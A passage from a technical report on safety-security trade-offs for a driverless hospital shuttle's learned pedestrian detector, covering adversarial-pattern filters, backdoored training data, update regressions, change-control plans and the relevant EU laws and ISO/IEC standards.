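| 1 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.26 more injuries |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 fewer injuries |
| 100 | 24 | 0.5 | 23.5 fewer injuries |

Nobody knows which row of the table describes the hospital campus, and it can't be determined from a feasibility rating. The attack rate could also move from the top row to the bottom row in a week if someone published a pattern that worked.

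The break-even point is uncertain too. If attackers learned to evade the filter so that it caught only 20% of attacks, the break-even point would rise to 8.3 per million. If one false braking in 1,000 injured someone, it would rise to 21 per million. But being hit by a shuttle is usually worse than falling over inside one, and if the team counted a successful attack as equal to ten falls, the break-even point would drop to 0.2 per million. People who agree about the attack rate could therefore still disagree about whether to use the filter.

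The team can do a similar calculation for robust training. If the training doubled the camera's ordinary miss rate to 2 in 1,000 and the lidar still missed 1 person in 1,000, accidental failures to brake would rise from 1 to 2 in a million encounters. Halving the success rate of attacks to 15% would outweigh that increase only if attackers targeted more than about 6.7 encounters per million.

### Designs that avoid the choice

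The calculation assumes that the filter always runs and that its alarms cause hard braking, but the team can change both. If an alarm made the shuttle brake gently, perhaps only one false alarm in 100,000 would injure a passenger, and the break-even point would fall to 0.2 per million. But braking half as hard, at 1.25 instead of 2.5 metres per second squared, would double the stopping distance from 5 to 10 metres, so the filter would have to recognise the pattern sooner.

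The team could also run the filter only in heavy spray, when the lidar is least reliable. If heavy spray affects 1% of encounters, false braking would fall by 99%. The filter would then give no protection against someone who sends the lidar false signals on a dry day, so the team would need another defence against that attack.

Seats with belts would reduce injuries from all hard braking, including braking that an attacker triggers, so they would probably be worth fitting even if nobody ever attacked a shuttle. The maker could also install the filter but leave it off until someone publishes a working pattern, provided the maker has already tested the filter and someone is watching for such patterns.

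Teams are more likely to find alternatives like these if their requirements don't prescribe a particular solution. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) cites advice to state the protection a system must provide, not the mechanism. For example, the requirement "a printed pattern must not prevent the shuttle from braking for its wearer" allows a team to choose a better lidar, which "filter the camera images" does not.

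### Finding conflicts

In *Towards combined safety and security constraints analysis*, Pereira, Hirata and colleagues propose checking every safety constraint against every security constraint. The safety and security teams first agree on the system's purpose and the losses they want to prevent. The safety team then derives its constraints with STPA, and the security team uses NIST SP 800-30, a US guide to security risk assessment. They write each constraint in four parts: who acts, whether they must or must not act, what the action is, and when the constraint applies. Software can then look for pairs in which one constraint requires an action and the other forbids it in the same circumstances.

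Pereira and colleagues studied a bank's revolving door with a metal detector, pairing each of 12 safety constraints with each of 10 security constraints to give 120 pairs. In one pair, the safety constraint required a guard to unlock the door in an emergency, while the security constraint forbade unlocking it. For such conflicts, the researchers suggest either redesigning the system or narrowing the constraints so that they apply at different times or places. For the bank door, they separated the entrance from the exit, so that in an emergency the guard unlocks only the exit.

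The new constraints no longer contradict each other, but a fire crew might find the entrance locked. Teams should repeat the check after each change to the constraints and include the emergency services among the door's users. Pereira and colleagues found it practically impossible to do the combined analysis by hand for a larger example, an aircraft's flight management system.

This kind of check can miss conflicts between constraints that mention different actions. Nigam and colleagues similarly first look for requirements that share a signal name, such as the door-lock signal, then use a logic solver to test whether they contradict each other. For the shuttle, "reject altered images" and "do not brake hard while passengers are standing" share neither an action nor a signal, so to find the conflict, someone has to know that rejecting an image can trigger the brakes.

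Pattern-based reasoning can supply some of that knowledge. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (Dantas and Nigam, 2022) describes common design solutions and their side effects in a form that a logic solver can use. For example, a firewall may block safety messages if it is on a channel that carries them, but it does no harm elsewhere. Engineers can use the solver to determine which case applies from the system's layout. The patterns include firewalls, watchdogs and duplicate channels but no filters for neural networks, so the shuttle team would have to write its own descriptions of its filter and the false braking.

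*Workflow for Conflict and Reinforcement Identification Based on STPA and STRIDE* (Carniel, Bezerra and Hirata, 2025) looks instead for mechanisms that compete for resources. This could reveal that AdROD and the pedestrian tracker need the same processor.

None of these checks shows which requirement should take priority. Li and Hankin score a design's safety by counting the safe conditions it meets and subtracting the unsafe ones. They score security the same way and flag any change that raises one score and lowers the other. Every condition has equal weight, so a failed brake counts as much as a failed warning light. Kolb and colleagues found no new measures for such trade-offs in any of the modelling methods they surveyed.

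### Who decides, and what they record

Some conflicts appear only after something has gone wrong. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) gives the example of a Facebook outage in which a security response locked out the engineers who needed remote access to repair the fault, so someone had to go to the equipment in person. If the shuttle company cut all remote connections after a suspected break-in, its operator could no longer move a shuttle that had stopped in front of the emergency entrance.

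The company should therefore name the people who can make such decisions before an incident occurs. The security lead might be allowed to cut any connection, but need the duty safety manager's agreement to cut the one that carries stop commands. A named executive could settle design disagreements after hearing both teams. The executive needs enough time and technical knowledge to understand the consequences because, as Johnson and Kelly point out, trade-offs between safety and security involve complex interactions.

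When a conflict is unavoidable, *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* recommends deciding it by agreed priorities and assessed risk, then recording the reasons. The shuttle team's record for the filter might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Conflict | Resisting printed patterns against avoiding false braking |
| Decision | Run the filter only in heavy spray, and brake gently on its alarms |
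| Decided by | Head of engineering, after hearing both teams |
| Assumptions | The filter catches 80% of attacks and gives false alarms in 0.5% of encounters |
| Rejected options | Filter always on, because nobody could show that attacks were common enough |
| Reopen if | Someone publishes a working pattern, false alarms exceed 0.5%, or the camera model changes |

Without a record of the reasons, an engineer who joined later might switch the filter on permanently, thinking that more protection is better. The record also helps when installing a security update would mean replacing the version that passed the safety tests.

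### Should safety always win?

Always putting safety before security is a sensible rule when the security requirement protects only money or secrets. For example, the shuttle should stop for a pedestrian even if its software licence has expired, and accident investigators should get the detailed explanations they need even if the maker wants to keep its network secret.

The rule doesn't help the team decide about the filter, because people could get hurt either way. If "safety" meant only protection from accidents, the rule would always require rejecting the filter, even if attackers were injuring a pedestrian every week. Nigam and colleagues similarly argue that an airbag isn't safe if an intruder can easily set it off.

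Applying the rule also requires knowing what kind of emergency is under way. Pereira and colleagues note that this is often difficult and that safety and security emergencies can happen together. For example, if a bank unlocks every door whenever the fire alarm sounds, a robber can open the doors by setting off the alarm.

A better rule is to prioritise preventing injury, whether the cause is an accident or an attack. Suppose the shuttle receives a remote stop command that fails its authentication check. Ignoring the command could be fatal if the operator sent it and a fault corrupted it on the way, but braking hard would let anyone with a transmitter throw passengers to the floor. The shuttle could instead slow gently and ask the operator to confirm. An attacker could still delay the service, but would be much less likely to hurt anyone.

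## Updating a learned component after certification

A safety approval covers the version of a system that the maker tested. If the shuttle's camera network changes, the old miss rates and braking test results may no longer apply to the vehicles on the road. Safety engineers therefore prefer to freeze an approved version, while security engineers want to replace it as soon as somebody finds a weakness.

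This conflict is manageable in ordinary software. If a patch changes ten lines of the update service, engineers can trace which functions use those lines and retest them. But retraining a neural network can alter all of its weights, so its output may change in any scene, including scenes unrelated to the weakness being fixed.

### The pressure to patch quickly

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers are using software designed for authorised security testing, often with cheap open models. The NCSC said the weaknesses were not new, but that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. It also said good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

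Defenders are also finding more weaknesses, so there are more patches. The NCSC's head said in a speech that the Linux kernel project had fixed over a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In May, the NCSC had already told organisations to install updates faster, plan for the disruption and replace systems they could not patch, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. Industrial plants work differently, and Parsons, in *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems*, advises security staff to analyse each patch with the plant's engineers and put safety first.

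The shuttle maker needs to follow both kinds of advice. The attacks that the NCSC describes threaten its update server, which it can patch in days without changing the camera network. They are weaker evidence that the network itself needs urgent updates. An emergency there would more likely begin when someone publishes a pattern that fools it or discovers poisoned images in its training data.

### An update that repairs 90 scenes and breaks 70

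In this invented example, the maker keeps 10,000 difficult recorded scenes, each with a pedestrian in it. The old network misses the pedestrian in 200 of them. The maker retrains it and runs both versions on every scene:

| | New network detects | New network misses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old network detects | 9,730 | 70 | 9,800 |
| Old network misses | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 9,820 | 180 | 10,000 |

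Total failures fall from 200 to 180, so a report that gave only the totals would show an improvement. But the new network misses 70 people whom the old one detected. Researchers call these negative flips, and their rate here is 70/10,000, or 0.7%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides the flips by the new model's errors. Here that gives 70/180, so the update caused 39% of the new network's failures.

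The team should check who the 70 people are. Suppose 400 of the scenes show wheelchair users. The old network missed 8 of them, and the new one misses the same 8 and another 40. The miss rate for wheelchair users has risen from 2% to 12%, on a hospital campus, while the overall rate has fallen. The team should also check whether the lidar missed any of the same 70 people.

### How often updates cause regressions

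Regressions can appear even when the design and data are unchanged. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the changes were equally split between better and worse, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the images without improving overall accuracy.

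Larger improvements don't prevent regressions either. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within families of open language models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, yet on HumanEval, a small programming test, each updated model failed at least 8% of the problems the old model had solved (10 to 17 out of 43 to 125). These figures don't predict the rate for a pedestrian detector, and they use a different denominator from Yan and colleagues, who divide by all the test images.

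According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips in classifiers are most likely when developers add categories. If the shuttle maker taught its network to tell scooter riders from pedestrians, it should check especially carefully for pedestrians that the network no longer recognises. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an update can also make a model vulnerable to attacks that the old version withstood. The team therefore has to repeat its printed jacket tests for each new network, even if the ordinary test scores improve.

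### Reducing regressions

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by adding a penalty to the training. For each training image, the penalty is

(α + β × c) × D,

where D is the distance between the two models' outputs, and c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The constants α and β set the strength of the penalty, which holds the new model closest to the old one where the old one was right. In one experiment this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and barely changed the error rate. A simpler method, which gave extra weight to images that the old model had classified correctly, raised the flip rate on another dataset from 7.77% to 11.07%.

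The penalty could preserve a backdoor. On a poisoned image with a false label, the old network's wrong answer matches the label, so the method treats that answer as correct and trains the new network to copy it. The shuttle maker should remove suspect images before using this method.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions another approach, which is to combine the old model's predictions with the new model's. If the shuttle ran both networks and braked when either detected a person, it would fail to brake only in the 110 scenes where both miss the person. This would require more computing and probably cause more false braking.

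Sheng and Lu tried sending only the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. One of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. Falling back to the old model fixes some regressions but also discards some of the new model's correct answers.

### Five ways to respond to a weakness

The maker can often reduce the danger without changing the network. The next table lists the maker's options, roughly in order of how much would have to be reapproved. The times are illustrative.

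| Response | Speed | Evidence needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict operation, for example by slowing down in spray | Hours | Braking tests at the lower speed, and confirmation from every shuttle | Patients arrive late, and the attacker has disrupted the service |
| Add or change a filter outside the network | Days if already tested, otherwise weeks | Share of attacks caught, false braking and added delay | Attackers adapt, or passengers fall |
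| Roll back to an earlier network | Hours to days | Proof that the earlier network lacks the weakness and works with the current software | Old faults return |
| Fine-tune the network | Weeks | All recorded scenes, a review of every new failure, and attack tests | Regressions, or a backdoor that survives |
| Retrain from the beginning | Months | Most of the original test programme, and checks on all the data | Regressions anywhere, or newly poisoned data |

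A rollback comes third because the tracker, sensors or routes may have changed since the earlier network was approved. If nothing else has changed, rolling back could need less work than a new filter.

The responses work best in combination. Suppose someone publishes a jacket pattern that works against the shuttle. The operator slows the fleet the same day, and the maker switches on a filter it tested last year. The maker then has several weeks to fine-tune the network and examine the regressions before anyone lifts the speed limit. If the attack instead poisoned the training images, rolling back helps only if the earlier network never learned from them, and fine-tuning may leave the backdoor in place, so the maker may have to retrain.

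A component retrained on a larger dataset can fail on inputs it previously handled correctly. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that the straightforward method, training again from the same pretrained model on the old and new data together, produces many of these errors, called negative flips.

### Change plans approved in advance

A regulator can save time by approving certain changes before the maker needs them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI, through predetermined change control plans. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its current guidance, recommends that a plan contain

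1. a description of the planned modifications
2. the method for developing, validating and implementing them
3. an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new marketing submission for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that changes outside the plan may still need a submission, and that the manufacturer has labelling and quality duties. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities.

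The shuttle's maker could write a similar plan for its own safety assessor, although the FDA does not regulate shuttles. The plan might allow retraining on new images if the network's design and categories stay the same. It could require the maker to trace the images, replay the 10,000 scenes and repeat the attack tests. A new sensor or a higher speed would fall outside the plan.

The protection such a plan gives depends on its acceptance limits. The update in the example would pass a limit of "no more than 200 failures". A second limit, that no group's miss rate may rise by more than a tenth, would block it because the miss rate for wheelchair users rises by more than that. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) suggests that developers can compile a set of critical use cases for such comparisons. The shuttle maker could include every scene from a past accident or near miss and allow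 no new failures among them.

A plan can allow for attacks that nobody has invented yet by describing a type of response, such as "add images of a newly published pattern and fine-tune". It can also include advance approval for the speed restriction, so that nobody has to argue about it during an incident.

### UN Regulation 156 and ISO 24089

For cars, the main rules are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). The authority certifies the manufacturer's process for managing updates, rather than approving a list of future changes. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes how the agency, which is Britain's approval authority, audits that process and interviews the people involved. It names ISO 24089, the standard for software update engineering, as the closest match to the regulation.

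The maker then assesses each update. It records the purpose, the functions the update may affect, whether any of them are type-approved, and whether it asked an authority for approval. It must also confirm that the update will be carried out safely and securely and has passed verification and validation. One sign that an update affects the approval is that test results "no longer cover the vehicle after modification".

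A retrained camera network would probably meet that description, since the old results are weak evidence of which people the new network will miss. The listed records do not include a count of new failures, so the example update could pass validation on its total score and the file would look complete. The shuttle maker should add the table of repaired and broken scenes to its own records.

Updating vehicles already on the road raises a further legal problem. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, called for countries to harmonise their laws so that makers could send updates that affect a vehicle's approval to registered vehicles. Regulators were still working on this in April 2026. That month, France proposed letting makers seek separate approvals for the software in new and registered vehicles without repeating tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

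### What two EU laws add

The EU's AI Act will require a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment under this law too by specifying changes in advance in a change plan.

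The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, will require manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay. Where technically feasible, they must deliver security updates separately from updates that change functions. Separating them is straightforward for the shuttle's update service but much harder for the camera network, because retraining the network to resist a printed jacket may also change how well it detects a wheelchair.

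A security update that reduces cybersecurity risk without changing the product's intended purpose is not normally a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act. It could still be one under the AI Act if it was unplanned and made the system less accurate than that Act requires.

The Cyber Resilience Act and most of the AI Act do not apply to type-approved vehicles. EU type approval covers motor vehicles designed to exceed 25 kilometres per hour, so the maker of a slower shuttle should check which laws apply before planning updates.

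### The update channel as an attack path

The team's worksheet already covers an attacker who swaps the network before the server signs it, but an attacker could also misuse genuine releases:

| Attack | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Send an old network with a valid signature | A known weakness returns | Shuttles refuse older versions unless the maker signs a new rollback order |
| Block updates | Shuttles keep a network that the maker has repaired elsewhere | Each shuttle reports its version, and slows down if it goes too long without contact |
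| Combine parts of different releases | The network and tracker no longer work together | One signature covers the complete set |

The rollback rule shows why the team has to design the emergency responses and the security controls together. The maker needs to be able to roll shuttles back to an older version, but if shuttles accepted any older version with a valid signature, an attacker could roll them back too.

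Regulation 156 requires the maker to document how it secures the update process and protects the software identification numbers stored on vehicles. Those numbers help an inspector identify a vehicle's software.

Releasing an update to a few shuttles first limits the damage from a malicious or faulty version, but it is a poor way to find regressions. Suppose a fleet of 20 shuttles meets 300,000 pedestrians a year, and the new failures occur in 0.35 of every 1,000 encounters. Two shuttles would meet about 575 pedestrians in a week, which gives them only an 18% chance of encountering a new failure. A 95% chance would take about three and a half months. Replaying the recorded scenes reveals 70 of the new failures before the update is released.

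The maker should therefore decide in advance which checks it may shorten in an emergency. It could cut the trial on two shuttles from a month to a day if the fleet is already running at reduced speed. It should never skip the scene replay or let one person sign a release alone, because an attacker who knows that urgent updates get fewer checks has a reason to create an emergency.

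## What the standards require and how far they cover machine learning

Before an assessor can approve the shuttle or an update to it, the maker must show that it meets written requirements. These are spread across more than a dozen standards, laws and guides. Most deal with either safety or security, and only some mention learned components.

A standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory. International standards and technical specifications (TS) can contain requirements that an assessor can check. A technical report (TR) only gives information and advice. A committee can publish a publicly available specification (PAS) before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

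### Which documents apply

Makers of industrial equipment usually start with IEC 61508, the general standard for electronics and software that perform safety functions, and IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems. IEC TR 63069 explains how to use the two together, and IEC TS 63074 applies IEC 62443 to the safety controls of machines. Car makers use ISO 26262 for safety, ISO/SAE 21434 for security and ISO/PAS 8800 for AI. UL 4600, an American standard, covers autonomous products such as driverless vehicles.

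Other documents apply to AI in any industry. ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, cover AI in safety functions, while ETSI EN 304 223 and the draft prEN 18282 cover the security of AI systems. The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation are laws. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and partner agencies have published advice on AI in operational technology (computers that control physical processes).

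| Document | Link between safety and security | Learned components | Status in late 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Hazard analysis must consider malicious acts | Some, in the new edition | 2010 edition current, third in final approval | No |
| IEC TR 63069 | Advice on joint use of IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 | No | 2019 report, successor planned | No |
| IEC TS 63074 | Attacks that disable a machine's safety controls | No | Published 2023 | No |
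| ISO 26262 | Safety and security teams must communicate | Not specifically | Published 2018 | No, but customers often demand it |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Threat ratings must include harm to people | Not specifically | Published 2021 | No, but it helps makers meet UN Regulation 155 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Mainly safety | Yes | Published 2024, new parts proposed | No |
| UL 4600 | Safety case must take account of security | Yes | Published | No |
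| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Describes attacks on models as a safety risk | Yes | Published 2024 | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | General points on how threats affect safety | Yes | Committee draft in April | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | None | Yes | Published | No |
| prEN 18282 | Security risks feed into overall risk management | Yes | Draft | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Requires robustness and cybersecurity | Yes | In force, duties postponed | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
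| Machinery Regulation | Safety controls must withstand foreseeable attacks | Yes, if "self-evolving" | Adopted 2023 | Yes, from January 2027 |
| CISA guidance | Advice on both | Yes | Published December 2025 | No |

ISO 26262 is for series-production road vehicles, and the shuttle is too slow for EU type approval, but its maker can still follow the car standards voluntarily.

### Industrial safety standards

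The third edition of IEC 61508 will replace the 2010 edition. Voting on part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

The new edition's security requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis, where analysts must consider malicious and unauthorised actions. They have to turn to IEC 62443 and similar standards for the protections. BSI's draft of the same part adds that if a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable risk, the maker must protect against it in every relevant phase of the system's life. An analyst could therefore list "someone poisons the training images" as a cause of a hazard but find nothing in IEC 61508 about how to prevent it.

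For AI, the draft uses the three technology classes from TR 5469. Engineers can develop and check class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards aren't sufficient for class II, but engineers can identify other methods that provide the necessary properties. For class III, no adequate methods are known. The shuttle's camera network would probably be class II, which the draft covers only in combination with TS 22440.

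That specification, TS 22440, is unfinished. Part 1 will contain the requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. The comment period on the committee draft of part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. Until TS 22440 is published, a maker who wants to use a class II network in a safety function has only the advice in TR 5469.

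IEC TS 63074 is narrower, covering only deliberate attacks that could stop a machine's safety controls from working (IEC, 2023). It excludes rewiring, swapped components and physical bypasses, so it would not cover an attendant who taped over a sensor to keep to the timetable. Other machinery standards deal with some bypasses of this kind.

### Why ordinary security standards are not enough

Established functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the report word for word.

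TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of malicious input. One kind breaks the software, for example by overflowing a memory buffer, and ordinary security standards deal with it. The other kind makes a model give a wrong answer while the software runs correctly, as a pattern printed on a jacket can. Following existing standards for non-AI systems is not sufficient to deal with this second kind.

The report advises working out how an attack would affect functional safety before choosing countermeasures. It also suggests that protection may be unnecessary if an attack could hurt only the attackers. This exception would not apply to the shuttle maker, because someone who poisons the images endangers other people. The report describes poisoning in one sentence, calls the protection of training and data collection a known issue, and states that it does not cover how to control malicious action.

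Teams that combine these documents have to check how each one uses its terms. TR 5469 uses "model poisoning" for planting malicious training data. prEN 18282 uses "data poisoning" for that, and "model poisoning" for tampering with the model itself or with pretrained components.

### AI security standards

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, has 13 principles that run from design to disposal. ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025, and IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) gives its publication date as 15 January 2026. The Estonian standards catalogue, EVS, lists no EU law connected with the standard.

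Several of its provisions would help with the yellow-bag attack. Developers must analyse threats, and their threat modelling should include data poisoning. They must also assess the risks of external components and check external providers. But recording the source of training data is compulsory only for data from public sources, and is just a recommendation for other data, including bought images. The provisions also do not require anyone to work out whether a poisoned model could injure somebody, so a company could meet all of them without involving its safety team.

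The draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, is meant to help companies meet Article 15(5) of the AI Act. The national members of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been able to comment on it since 7 May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

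For each type of attack, the draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. Against poisoned images, the shuttle maker might trace the images' origins (prevent), inspect samples (detect), slow the fleet (respond) and retrain the network (resolve). "Control" means limiting the consequences, so the maker could reasonably list the separate lidar check as a control measure. Listing it would give the security team a reason to find out how well the lidar works in spray.

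The draft also has a compulsory annex of AI-specific assets and a clause on testing resistance to poisoning. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because backdoor detectors are so unreliable, but it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement.

CEN-CENELEC intend the results to feed into the AI system's overall risk management, not a separate process. The draft's two definitions of risk could make this harder. "Risk" combines the probability and severity of harm, as in the AI Act, but "cybersecurity risk" refers to loss or disruption, and a note connects it with harm to an organisation. A security analyst who used only the second definition might rate the risk from the poisoned detector by the cost of withdrawing the shuttles and leave out the harm to the pedestrian.

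### Binding law

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must cope with errors and faults, and resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, security measures must address the attacks named in the article, which include data poisoning and adversarial examples. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product safety law.

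The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, connects attacks to injuries most directly. It requires a machine's control system to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. To show that a machine meets these requirements, the manufacturer needs to know which failures could hurt people and how someone could cause them.

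Safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" need an independent assessment. It is debatable whether this wording covers a network like the shuttle's, which learns in the maker's laboratory and stays fixed until the next update. A cautious maker would check with the assessment body before finishing the design.

The CISA guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), imposes no duties, but it advises operators to keep people in charge and provide fail-safes, and warns against letting language models make safety decisions. The shuttle operator's rule that ordinary code must check the signed brake-test record fits this advice, because the maintenance agent can request a shuttle's return but cannot authorise it.

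### A poisoned pedestrian detector under the car standards

Suppose the shuttle maker follows all the car standards, and an attacker plants the yellow-bag images with its supplier.

Under ISO 26262, the safety team assigns an ASIL and a safety goal to "no braking for a pedestrian". If the team found the backdoor, it would treat it as a systematic fault. The standard also requires the company to maintain communication between its safety and security staff, but doesn't specify what they must tell each other, so a monthly meeting could satisfy the requirement even if nobody mentioned the image supplier.

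ISO 21448 would cover a network that missed people with yellow bags by accident, but it excludes cybersecurity threats.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the security team must rate each threat's effect on safety, money, operation and privacy in its TARA. The company and its suppliers must also agree on who will do which security work. The standard's process can deal with poisoning if somebody lists the training images as an asset, but unlike prEN 18282, the standard has no list of machine-learning assets to prompt them to do so.

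ISO/PAS 8800 is the standard that deals most directly with the images. ISO published it in 2024, although some references give the date as 2022. It explains how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems and how work on the AI connects with safety work on the whole vehicle. It also treats datasets as something to specify, check and maintain. Those checks could reveal that wheelchair users are missing from the images or that labels are wrong, but are less likely to reveal a well-hidden backdoor. In February 2026, ISO registered proposals for two new parts, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements.

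None of these standards clearly requires a record that connects the supplier's images to the braking hazard. They also don't specify how much evidence against tampering is enough for a given ASIL. ASIL D determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the software, but not how many purchased images they must inspect or whether they must buy from two suppliers.

UL 4600 partly fills the first gap because it requires a safety case for the whole product, including its machine learning, and expects a security plan. An assessor could ask why the maker believes nobody has tampered with the training images, but the maker would still have to decide what counts as a good answer.

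### What a joint analysis should contain

The shuttle maker can prepare one set of records that serves most of these documents:

1. a hazard list that shows deliberate causes beside accidental ones, as the new IEC 61508 requires
2. a TARA in which the safety team has checked the safety ratings
3. an inventory of AI assets and their sources, including bought images and pretrained models
4. measures and test results for each serious threat, under the five headings in prEN 18282
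5. a record of conflicts between safety and security, and of who settled them
6. a list of events that reopen the analysis, such as a change of supplier.

The entries should refer to one another by number so that an assessor can start with "no braking for a pedestrian" and follow the references to the supplier's contract, the image inspection and the lidar tests. If a reference points to an entry that doesn't exist, the teams have probably missed something.

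### Separate standards or a single one

The committees have mostly kept safety and security standards separate but linked. IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), takes this approach by defining a "security environment", an area in which "all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Safety engineers working inside it can concentrate on faults, and each field keeps its own specialists and methods.

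A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures* defended this approach with the example of an attacker who can load any software onto a device and use it to cause a train collision. It is hard to see how anyone could build a safe device without assuming that security measures keep such an attacker out.

Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist involved in revising IEC 61508, disputed the claim that the two analyses can be completely separate. In *IEC TR 63069*, Ladkin (2019) agreed with another contributor that the authors had ignored the harm security measures can do to safety. Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, called the report's idea of a security environment "overly-strong" and its method of security analysis incomplete. On the shuttle, for example, encryption that delays brake commands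 past their time limit is in place and effective as a security measure, but it stops the brakes from working.

Machine learning further weakens the idea of a security environment, because safety engineers cannot assume that its countermeasures work against some attacks. The environment can keep intruders out of the shuttle's computers, but it can't keep a jacket printed with a deceptive pattern out of the camera's view. Poisoned images can also enter the environment through an ordinary purchase.

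A single standard would force safety and security specialists to agree on terms and produce one argument. About five of the 30 pages in TR 63069 cover terms that have more than one definition. A single standard would also make it less likely that two teams each meet their own requirements but both miss a threat.

A joint standard for safety and security would probably be out of date when it appeared. The third edition of IEC 61508 has taken 16 years, while MITRE updates its catalogue of attacks on AI every month. A joint standard would also need a common test of when a risk is low enough. The IET lists this among the difficulties of joining the two fields, because "reasonably practicable" risk reduction, a familiar test in British safety law, is hard to define for cybersecurity.

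Separate standards with a compulsory link are therefore the better choice. The link should require the teams to share the safety team's hazards and safety goals, the security team's attack paths, and any countermeasure that could affect a safety function. DIN's planned specification, *Framework for safety and security*, may be a step towards such a link. The project began in April 2025 and will set requirements as well as recommendations on the subject TR 63069 covers.

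It will link IEC 61508 to IEC 62443, but the shuttle also needs a link to the standards for AI. TS 22440 would be a natural place for that link, since experts in AI and functional safety are writing it together. So far, BSI's published scope for part 3 includes only "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety".

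## Cybersecurity in the risk management of AI medical devices

Medical device makers have something close to the compulsory link between safety and security that other industries lack. They keep a safety file under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks them to add a separate security assessment that feeds into it. The FDA's guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), is not binding, but since March 2023 US law has required makers of most internet-capable devices to include cybersecurity information when they apply to sell them.

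### The ISO 14971 process

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer

1. describes the device's intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee
2. identifies hazards and the hazardous situations they could lead to
3. estimates the risk of each situation and decides whether it is acceptable
4. reduces unacceptable risks, and checks that the controls work and create no new risks
5. weighs the overall remaining risk against the device's benefits
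6. collects information once the device is in use, and reopens the file when necessary.

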